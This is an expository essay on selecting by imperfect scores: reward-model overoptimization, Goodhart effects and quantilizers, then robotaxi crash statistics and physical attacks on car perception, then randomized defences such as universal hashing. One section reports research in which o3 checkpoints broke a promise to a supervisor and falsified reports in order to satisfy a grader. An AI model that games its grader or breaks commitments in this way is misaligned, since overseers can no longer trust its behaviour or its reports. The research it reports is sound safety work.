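Suppose the values of typical projects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Project A's estimated value is 3, with an error standard deviation of 2, and project B's is 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The adjusted values are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice. The adjustment depends on knowing how the errors are distributed, including the rare large ones that a small sample seldom contains.

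If the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with the same spread, the adjustment lowers every high estimate but doesn't change the ranking, so picking the highest estimate is still the best policy. Under these conditions, comparing more projects also improves the choice on average. With other kinds of error, comparing more projects can make the choice worse.

### Overoptimization

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* contains a small example of this. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible answers. It gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) the other 2% of the time. The grader scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare bad one slightly above both. Returning the highest-scoring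 of several samples gives these averages:

| Answers sampled | Grader's score | True quality | Chance of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

The first few samples mostly replace the mediocre answer with the good one, but later samples mostly replace the good answer with the bad one. During this *overoptimization*, the grader's score keeps rising, so a company that watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

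Developers of language models face this problem with *reward models*, networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized a language model against them. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the large model's score followed

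$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

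They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $2M$ answers is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the mean. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

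$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments with $M$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gain followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. This 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither measured errors that arise because the model's judgments differ from what people want.

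Choosing from more candidates can still help overall when the scores are imperfect. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, a second simulation predicted and scored their results, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions.

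| Across 60 tasks | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty predictions | 75 candidates, accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The faulty predictions removed most of the safety benefit, and on some tasks the extra candidates made the results worse. When the arm had to put down a banana, it broke a safety rule in 40% of runs with five candidates and 80% with 50. This was one of the worst tasks, and each setting had only ten runs.

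Khattar and colleagues also tried a filter that rejected every movement the simulation predicted to be unsafe. When predictions of where objects would end up were noisy, the system still selected an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it chose among five candidate movements, and in 161 when it chose among 75. No filter based on the same predictions could have caught these movements, because the simulation had predicted they were safe.

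### Why the size of the largest errors matters

The tallest person in a stadium is only slightly taller than the next tallest, but the richest may own more than everyone else combined. Wealth is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Height, which lacks this property, is *light-tailed*.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. They consider outputs that score above a threshold $t$, and raise $t$ indefinitely. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough, a very high score still indicates high quality, and the average of $V$ grows without limit (if $V$ itself is unbounded). If the error has a much heavier tail than quality does, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, and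 the average of $V$ falls back to what it was without selection. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error.

Developers often limit the KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$, for $x$ of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and scores above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 lifts the average score to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. Judged only by average score and divergence, this would be a great success, even if the extra score is all error.

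Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Mixing in the best example they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the theorems that guarantee good results also require errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice.

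When errors are not independent of true quality, selection can be worse than no selection at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example in which errors are heavy-tailed, large errors tend to occur on poor outputs, and selection drives true quality to its minimum. In this example, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how selection affects quality.

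### Quantilizers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal does much worse than one that acts at random. Random behaviour is useless but fairly safe because it takes skill to cause a disaster. At an electricity company, for example, a coding agent that typed at random would rarely get a change accepted and would be even less likely to bring down the grid. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results, though a designer would still have to find that amount.

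Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on optimization that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted base distribution $B$, such as the trades human traders would make. It ranks the possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probabilities under $B$.

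An action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. (An action on the boundary may fall partly inside.) Let $c(x) \ge 0$ be the cost of action $x$ that the score leaves out. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_x B(x)\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{B}[c].$$

This is the density-ratio bound with $K = 1/q$, and it holds for any such cost, including one nobody has thought of. A rule that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely would break the bound if all the cost fell on that action. Among rules within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the top-scoring actions as much weight as the limit allows.

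In the grader example, bad answers make up 0.1% of the base distribution and all of them are in the top 1%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ therefore returns a bad answer 10% of the time, which is the maximum the bound allows. The company could approximate this quantilizer by sampling 10,000 answers and picking at random from the 100 with the highest scores, about ten of which would be bad. Picking the highest-scoring answer of the 10,000 would almost always return a bad one.

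*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a quantilizer on a small grid. Up to four squares gave a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the faulty square. The quantilizer achieved a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, although its results varied more between runs. Khattar and colleagues tried a related rule on the robot arm, choosing movements at random with higher odds for higher scores. When the simulation made the arm respond too weakly, the rule raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. It helped much less when the predictions of object positions were noisy.

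The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. A quantilizer that imitates reckless traders can be up to $1/q$ times as reckless as they are. The base distribution must also contain enough good actions. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the grader gives top marks to a wrong solution once in 1,000. Wrong solutions with top marks outnumber correct ones by 100 to 1, and no choice of $q$ improves that ratio.

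A rare harm may still be ruinous. If one base action in a million causes a market crash, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may cause a crash as often as once in 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one crash could reach 63%. This hundredfold increase can also compound within a single plan. Quantilizing each of five steps separately at $q = 0.01$ can make a particular plan $100^5$, or ten billion, times as likely as under the base distribution. A designer can avoid this by applying $q$ to whole plans.

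A small $q$ gives little protection. With $q = 0.001$, the quantilizer in the grader example returns a bad answer every time. A large $q$ gives little improvement over the base distribution. To choose $q$ well, the designer needs a reasonably good estimate of the base's expected cost, which is hard to measure when most of it comes from rare disasters.

### Models that side with their grader

In reinforcement learning, the optimizer changes the model itself, strengthening whatever behaviour earned high scores. A model can earn high scores on many different tasks by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that does what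 they intend.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read documents describing a company whose grader rewards finishing the task and whose leaders want honesty. The other read documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

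| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on harmless style preferences, such as single versus double quotation marks. On average, the tendency to follow the grader increased during training, but the evidence was mixed on some of these tests. Since the tested versions had no safety training, the figures do not show how often the released o3 breaks promises.

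For a company that relies on a grader, this kind of model would invalidate the calculation at the start. The 63% figure is based on a model that produces misgraded answers by accident, once in every 1,000 answers. A model that can predict which answers the grader overrates could produce one on its first attempt.

### When selection does not favour errors

Some scoring errors have no effect on selection. Wahi points out that a grader that adds the same amount to every score ranks answers as a perfect grader would. Errors that are unrelated to the score also do no special harm. If misgraded answers receive the same spread of scores as the others, one of them comes top 0.1% of the time, however many answers the company samples. The analyst's random errors do not meet this condition because they raise some of the estimates, even though they are unrelated to the projects' true values.

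Weak optimization often improves quality substantially while adding little risk. If quality follows a bell curve and the grader is otherwise accurate, the best of ten answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a random one, and the risk of a bad answer is 1%. The best of 1,000 ordinary answers is 3.2 standard deviations better, about twice the gain, but the risk rises to 63%.

Developers can also correct the proxy during optimization by replacing the reward model at regular intervals with one trained on fresh judgments. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, using $k$ reward models in turn adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true score in reinforcement learning. Replacing the model reduces errors caused by unfamiliar answers, but random noise in the scores remains.

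A second grader can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it also misses one bad answer in 1,000, and the company uses it only to check the answer the first grader selected. The chance of accepting a bad answer from 1,000 samples then falls from 63% to 0.06%. If the company instead ranks answers by the lower of the two scores, both graders miss only about one bad answer in a million, and it takes about a million samples to bring the risk back to 63%. Graders trained on similar data are likely to share many errors, and then the second one adds much less protection.

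## Driving safety: miles travelled and attacks on perception

Driverless taxis make it possible to compare a failure rate in ordinary use with deliberate attacks on the same kind of system. The taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary traffic, enough to estimate how often they crash. Researchers have made signs, objects and patterns that mislead cameras and other sensors, and some members of the public have found cruder ways to interfere.

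### How many miles prove a low death rate

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far autonomous cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than US drivers do. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as an independent trial, the number of miles without a death that a fleet needs to reject a death rate of $p$ or more per mile, with confidence $C$, is

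$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ and $C = 95\%$, this is about 275 million miles, which follows from applying the $3/p$ rule for random tests to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars.

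When engineers discussed the RAND figures on a mailing list, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. The miles must come from the same natural distribution $D$, so miles driven in sunny suburbs cannot establish a death rate for a country with snow and motorways.

How much confidence the miles justify also depends on what engineers knew beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same list in December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop one without other evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks that a new car kills either a tenth as many people per mile as human drivers or three times as many. The safer car has a 90% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, and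 the more dangerous one has a 4% chance. If the car covers that distance without a death, an engineer who started with even odds is 96% sure that it is the safer one, while an engineer who started with only 10% confidence is 72% sure.

### What robotaxis have recorded

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At over 4 million miles a week, its fleet passed 275 million in early July. Reaching that distance is not enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that no deaths occur over those miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it compares more common outcomes.

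| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between districts.

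Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for crashes that police never hear about, which it assumes are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction.

The serious-injury comparison is based on few crashes. The published figures imply about three, where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%, but even the lower end is a large improvement.

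The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, it combines many versions of the software, and none of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. These limits matter if Waymo expands to other conditions, but they barely weaken the conclusion about the streets where it already operates.

### Altered road signs

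In the best-known attack on road-sign recognition, described in the 2018 paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A neural network then classified it as a different sign of the researchers' choosing in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The car only carried the camera, and the network's output did not affect how it drove.

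*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. In the original papers, the attacks had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average. On the commercial systems, 28 of 30 combinations of attack and target failed. The other two, both against one model's stop-sign recognition, worked every time. The average success rate of 6.67% therefore describes none of the systems, since two attacks always worked on one model and no tested attack worked on the other three.

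The paper suggests that many attacks failed because of *spatial memorization*. Once a car has recognized a sign, it stores the sign's location until it has driven past. One correct reading can be enough, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must fool the camera throughout the car's approach. If the camera misread each frame independently 84.8% of the time, the chance of misreading 20 frames in a row would be under 4%. Successive frames look much alike, so the true chance is higher, but the success rate on single images still overstates the danger.

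The same memory can help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the car accepts a sign after one reading, a false sign that it detects in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of being accepted within 20 frames. Requiring several readings might reduce this risk, but the car would then also need more readings to recover a real sign that someone had tried to hide.

These results are reassuring about attacks copied from research papers, which researchers had mostly designed on academic models. They are weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who buys one of the cars and adapts the attack to it. Similarly, adaptive attacks on language models later broke some defences that had stopped fixed attacks.

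### Misleading a car about distance

Some cars and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both pictures and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them. A regular pattern, such as the bars of a fence, contains several points that look alike, so the software may match the wrong pair.

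University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers there and at two Japanese universities found patterns that make several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models misjudge distance. An attacker could use such a pattern to make an obstacle seem nearer or farther away than it is, without covering the whole scene. In one driving test, the researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team worked in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site, which is closer to road conditions than a test on stored photographs, but the results do not show how often such a pattern would cause a crash in traffic.

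Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that repeated patterns also occur without an attacker. Ordinary driving tests cars against fences and other regularly spaced objects, but only at the frequency and in the positions in which they normally appear. An attacker can choose where and when a car encounters a pattern. Unexpected hard braking endangers whoever is driving behind, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in rear-end crashes. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers.

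Rampazzi's team also developed defences. They changed conventional software to detect repeated patterns and prevent a wrong match. For AI models, they altered the model itself instead of just training it on more examples of troublesome patterns. This seems the better approach, since an attacker can always look for a pattern that the examples left out.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack in which scratches on a camera lens produce streaks of light that shift the distances estimated by depth models and a 3D object detector. In a physical test with a stereo camera, the attack worked even though the second lens was clean. None of three defences neutralized it. Removing the streaks from the image reduced the error but risked erasing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. The researchers defeated the third defence, adversarial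 training, by adapting the attack to the retrained model. They recommend inspecting the optics instead of the depth estimates. The threat model is narrower than for a pattern on a wall, because the attacker has to reach a particular car's camera.

### Attacks on cameras and lidar

Many robotaxis also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and would not make the same matching errors as a stereo camera. But lidar has weaknesses of its own. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey attacks on all these parts. Here are some of them:

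| What the car encounters | What the researchers attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected onto a speed-limit sign | Sign classifier | Read 30 km/h as 80 km/h |
| Specially shaped objects beside the road | Lidar detection models | Took the objects for vehicles |
| False lidar signals consistent with the camera image | Three lidar-only designs and five models that combine camera and lidar | Misled the detection of objects |
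| Markings that resemble dirt on the road | Automated lane-centring | Steered to the left |

The false lidar signals matter because manufacturers often rely on one sensor to catch another's errors. That works well when the errors are independent, as those caused by fog and electrical noise might be, but an attacker who can make the false signals agree removes that independence.

Gupta and Passerone divide attacks by whether they target a system's data, its model or its inputs, and conclude that the inputs are the most exposed in practice. Corrupting training data usually requires access to the developer's systems. To attack the inputs, someone only has to place a misleading object beside the road, and they can put copies in other places. This comparison describes possible attacks and doesn't estimate how often they occur.

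The survey also finds that researchers use different datasets, models, threat models and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. A 90% success rate might refer to still images of a sign, frames of a video or a car's complete approaches to the sign. Estimating crashes from any of these rates requires knowing how the rest of the vehicle responds to the wrong information. The vehicle may have a map that already records the stop sign, or a planner that brakes for crossing traffic regardless of the sign.

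### One man with traffic cones

People who have interfered with robotaxis on public streets have mostly used simpler methods. Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police believe one man has attacked its cars there about 30 times since then. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he stopped a Waymo by pulling his Toyota in front of it, placed cones that its software treats as marking a closed area, and threw eggs at it. His car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, according to *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026), though nobody has established his motive.

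The reported harm was delay and a bill of roughly $2,000 for Waymo, with no crashes. A spokesman for the district attorney said at first that there had been no damage and therefore probably no crime. The office has since been collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop him.

Cones across a car's path normally mean roadworks or an accident, so the car is right to stop. A car that ignored them would be harder to trap but more dangerous to road workers. The man needed no knowledge of neural networks because he used a rule that the cars follow reliably. The cars did not crash, so these incidents are not failures if only crashes count, but they are failures for a taxi service that promises to take people where they want to go.

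One man made a rare input much more common by carrying out about 30 attacks in 11 or 12 weeks. In that time, the whole Waymo fleet would have about 30 injury crashes, at 0.67 per million miles and 4 million miles a week. His attacks do not affect the crash rates above, because the published data end in June and do not include Denver. A car that stops and gets covered in eggs would not count as an injury crash anyway.

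### What the mileage says about attacks

We can divide a crash rate $r$ into the part that would occur without attacks, $r_0$, and the part that attacks cause:

$$r = r_0 + a\,h,$$

where $a$ is the number of attacks per million miles and $h$ is the average chance that an attack leads to a crash. Mileage measures the total, $r$. It therefore includes the attacks that happened, at the frequency with which they happened, and it cannot forecast what $r$ will be if attackers become more numerous or find a method with a higher $h$.

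We also learn little about $h$ from long mileage when attacks are rare. Even if we treat the Denver incidents as 30 independent trials without a crash, we can rule out only a crash probability above about 10% per incident, with 95% confidence. The mileage includes no trials of an attack that nobody has yet tried on the road. Kalra and Paddock named cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, one that would not appear in the historical record of human driving.

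Still, a large safety margin gives some protection against errors in the forecast. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 0.2 per million miles below that of human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, attackers would have to cause about 40 additional serious crashes a year to cancel that advantage. Nothing in the reports from Denver is near that scale. Other people have set Waymo's cars on fire, slashed their tyres and covered them in graffiti, which is costly and sometimes frightening but does not make the cars drive dangerously.

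Human drivers can be attacked too. Someone can remove a stop sign, shine a laser into a driver's eyes or drop a stone from a bridge, and the human crash rate already includes whatever harm this causes. It would be unfair to compare a robotaxi under attack with a human driver whom nobody attacks. We do not usually worry about such attacks because few people want to cause random crashes, and those who do risk prison. Both facts also protect driverless cars, although someone who only wants to stop one may run very little risk, as the uncertainty about charges in Denver shows.

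The comparison with human drivers doesn't hold when an attack can be repeated across a fleet. Human drivers differ, and each can learn from a strange experience or get out and move a cone. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same sign until the operator changes the software. Forty serious crashes a year is many for one vandal with a pattern that sometimes causes hard braking, but it might be few for a reliable attack that anyone can copy from the internet. But the operator can also see incidents from the entire fleet and correct every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

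On present evidence, I would trust the crash record as a guide to the risk of an ordinary ride, including the small risk from the kinds of vandalism seen so far. But it is a poor guide to how a car would respond to a competent attacker, and more miles of the same kind would hardly improve it.

### What a combined safety claim would report

Waymo itself separates its crash record from its *safety case*, the structured argument and evidence it uses before release to show that a version is safe enough. A claim that covered both ordinary driving and attacks would need at least the following:

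- **Ordinary driving:** crash rates with confidence intervals, and the roads, weather and software versions they cover.
- **Attacks on the road:** how many the operator noticed during those miles, what the attackers did and what happened to the cars and passengers.
- **Staged attacks:** whether testers attacked a model, a sensor or a whole vehicle, what they knew and could touch, how many attempts they had, and which defences were switched on.
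- **Effects on driving:** how often the staged attacks caused collisions, emergency braking or departures from the lane, as well as how often they caused a misread sign.
- **Repetition:** whether an attack that works once also works on other cars and in other places, and how long the operator takes to notice and stop it.
- **Other harm:** stranded passengers, blocked streets and cars out of service.

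Gupta and Passerone recommend that a common benchmark include much of the testing information on this list, such as the number of trials and the statistical uncertainty. Companies would have to supply the data on attacks on the road and on how quickly the operator responds.

The results for staged attacks should stay separate from the crash rate per mile. Testers can estimate $h$ for a particular attack by trying it on a complete vehicle at a closed site, but to add $a\,h$ to the crash rate, they would also have to forecast $a$, the number of attacks per million miles. In Denver, $a$ depended largely on how often one man put out cones. Manufacturers have the same difficulty when they rate threats under vehicle cybersecurity standards.

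## Randomness that the adversary cannot see

A defender who cannot forecast what attackers will do can supply the randomness instead. Suppose a system flips coins as it works, and let $F_r$ be the set of inputs on which it fails when the coins come up $r$. The defender wants

$$\max_{x}\ \Pr_r\left[x \in F_r\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

This probability is taken only over the coins. The maximum covers every input, so it does not depend on the natural distribution, and an adversary who has to choose $x$ without knowing $r$ cannot make failure more likely than that maximum. The maximum can be small even if every outcome of the coins has bad inputs, as long as no single input is bad for many outcomes. Coins would not have helped the bank that failed to tie PINs to account numbers, because a rewritten card worked every time.

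### Universal hashing

A hash table stores records in numbered buckets so that a computer can find them quickly. A *hash function* calculates each record's bucket number from its key, such as a customer number. When a new key arrives, the computer compares it with every key already in its bucket.

A hash table that stores 1,000 keys in 1,000 buckets has 499,500 pairs of keys. If the keys land at random, each pair shares a bucket with probability 1 in 1,000, so storing them all takes about 500 comparisons on average. If every key lands in the same bucket, it takes 499,500. Random keys would do this with probability $10^{-2997}$, so no random test would show it. But if the hash function is the last three digits of the customer number, anyone can cause this by sending 1,000 numbers that end in 000.

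Carter and Wegman (1977), in *Universal Classes of Hash Functions*, proposed choosing the function at random. One of their constructions takes a prime number $M$ larger than every key, picks $a$ between 1 and $M-1$ and $c$ between 0 and $M-1$ at random, and uses

$$h(x) = \big((ax + c) \bmod M\big) \bmod 1000.$$

For any two different keys, the remainders after division by $M$ are equally likely to be any pair of different numbers below $M$. The keys collide only if those remainders have the same last three digits. Whatever the first remainder is, at most 1 in 1,000 of the other numbers below $M$ end in the same three digits, so the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000.

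This holds for every pair of keys chosen without seeing $a$ and $c$. Any 1,000 such keys therefore need at most 499.5 comparisons on average, even if an enemy picked them. For some classes of hash function, *Analysis of a Universal Class of Hash Functions* proves that, with as many keys as buckets, the probability that a given key shares its bucket with more than $t$ others is at most the smaller of $1/t^2$ and $11/t^4$. For $t = 10$, that limit is about 0.1%.

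The values of $a$ and $c$ must stay secret. If there are at least 999,001 possible keys, any function has to send at least 1,000 of them to the same bucket, and an attacker who knows $a$ and $c$ can work out which keys those are.

### Attacks on average-case speed

Programmers knew about universal hashing for decades but mostly used fixed hash functions, which were simple and fast on ordinary data. Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* that an attacker could find many colliding keys for such functions. In half an hour of computing, they found 46 eight-letter strings that left Perl's hash function in its starting state. Any three of these strings joined together did the same, which gave them over 97,000 colliding keys without further searching.

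They loaded about 90,000 such keys into the version of Perl they had attacked, which took 6,506 seconds, or nearly two hours. Another version, with a different hash function, loaded the same file in less than two seconds. A second file, built to attack that version, loaded slowly there and quickly in the first. Each file was slow only with the hash function it targeted, so an attacker who had to guess which of many functions was in use would usually have failed.

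Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intruders. Bro took 44.5 minutes to process about 65,000 chosen packets, compared with 0.86 minutes for random ones. They made it drop 71% of its traffic by sending such packets at less than the speed of a dial-up modem, which would have let a second attack pass unnoticed.

Using a complicated public hash function does not stop an attacker. The cryptographic function MD5 produces 128 bits, but a hash table has to reduce them to a bucket number. With half a million buckets, an ordinary computer of the time could find about five keys a second that landed in a chosen bucket. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, with the hash function chosen at random and the choice kept secret. On data too large for the processor's cache, their version ran at 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the crudest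 fixed function. Programmers can also avoid the need for secrecy by using a data structure with good worst-case performance, such as a balanced tree.

### A sorting adversary that waits for the coins

Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item as a *pivot*, separates the items below it from those above it, and sorts each group the same way. It is fast when the groups are of similar size. If the pivot is nearly always the smallest item left, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. *Killing Quicksort* (research!rsc, 2008) points out that the usual claim that quicksort is fast requires randomness in either the data or the program's choices, and that most implementations make no random choices.

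Many sorting programs compare items only by calling a separate function that returns which of two is larger. In *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, McIlroy (1999) exploited this by writing a comparison function that leaves the items' values undecided and settles them during the sort. When the program compares two undecided items, the function fixes the value of whichever is more likely to be the pivot, making it larger than all values fixed so far but smaller than every undecided one. Nearly all the remaining items then turn out to be larger than the pivot, so the program still has nearly all of them left to sort.

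The method works even when the program picks pivots at random. With random pivots, sorting any list of 4,096 items fixed in advance takes roughly 57,000 comparisons on average. Against the adversary, it takes 8,388,649, according to McIlroy's *antiqsort.c*, a test program in the OpenBSD operating system. The random choices give no protection because the adversary chooses the values after seeing the pivot.

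At the end of the sort, the adversary has produced an ordinary list of numbers, which an attacker can save and reuse to slow down a program with fixed pivots. The saved list is harmless against random pivots, since the next run makes new choices. The same test program gives 48,233 comparisons for heapsort, which has a worst case close to its average and makes no random choices that need to be hidden.

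### When a distribution can replace an adversary

Someone hides a coin in one of 100 boxes, and a searcher opens boxes until the coin turns up. If the hider knows that the searcher always opens the boxes in a particular order, the search may take 100 attempts. Opening them in a random order takes 50.5 attempts on average, wherever the coin is. If the hider instead chooses the box at random, with equal chances, every order of search takes 50.5 attempts on average, so no searcher can do better.

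The two numbers agree because of John von Neumann's *minimax theorem*. It covers games between two players with finitely many options in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Each such game has a value $v$. One player can randomize so as to lose no more than $v$ on average, whatever the other does, and the other can randomize so as to win at least $v$. (Security guards who randomize their patrols use the same idea.)

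In 1977 Andrew Yao treated the choice of an algorithm as such a game. One player picks a deterministic algorithm $a$, the other picks an input $x$, and the first pays the cost $C(a,x)$. A randomized algorithm is a distribution $R$ over deterministic ones. *Yao's principle*, which *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games* derives from von Neumann's theorem in this way, is that

$$\min_R \max_x \mathbb{E}_{a\sim R}\left[C(a,x)\right] = \max_Q \min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[C(a,x)\right].$$

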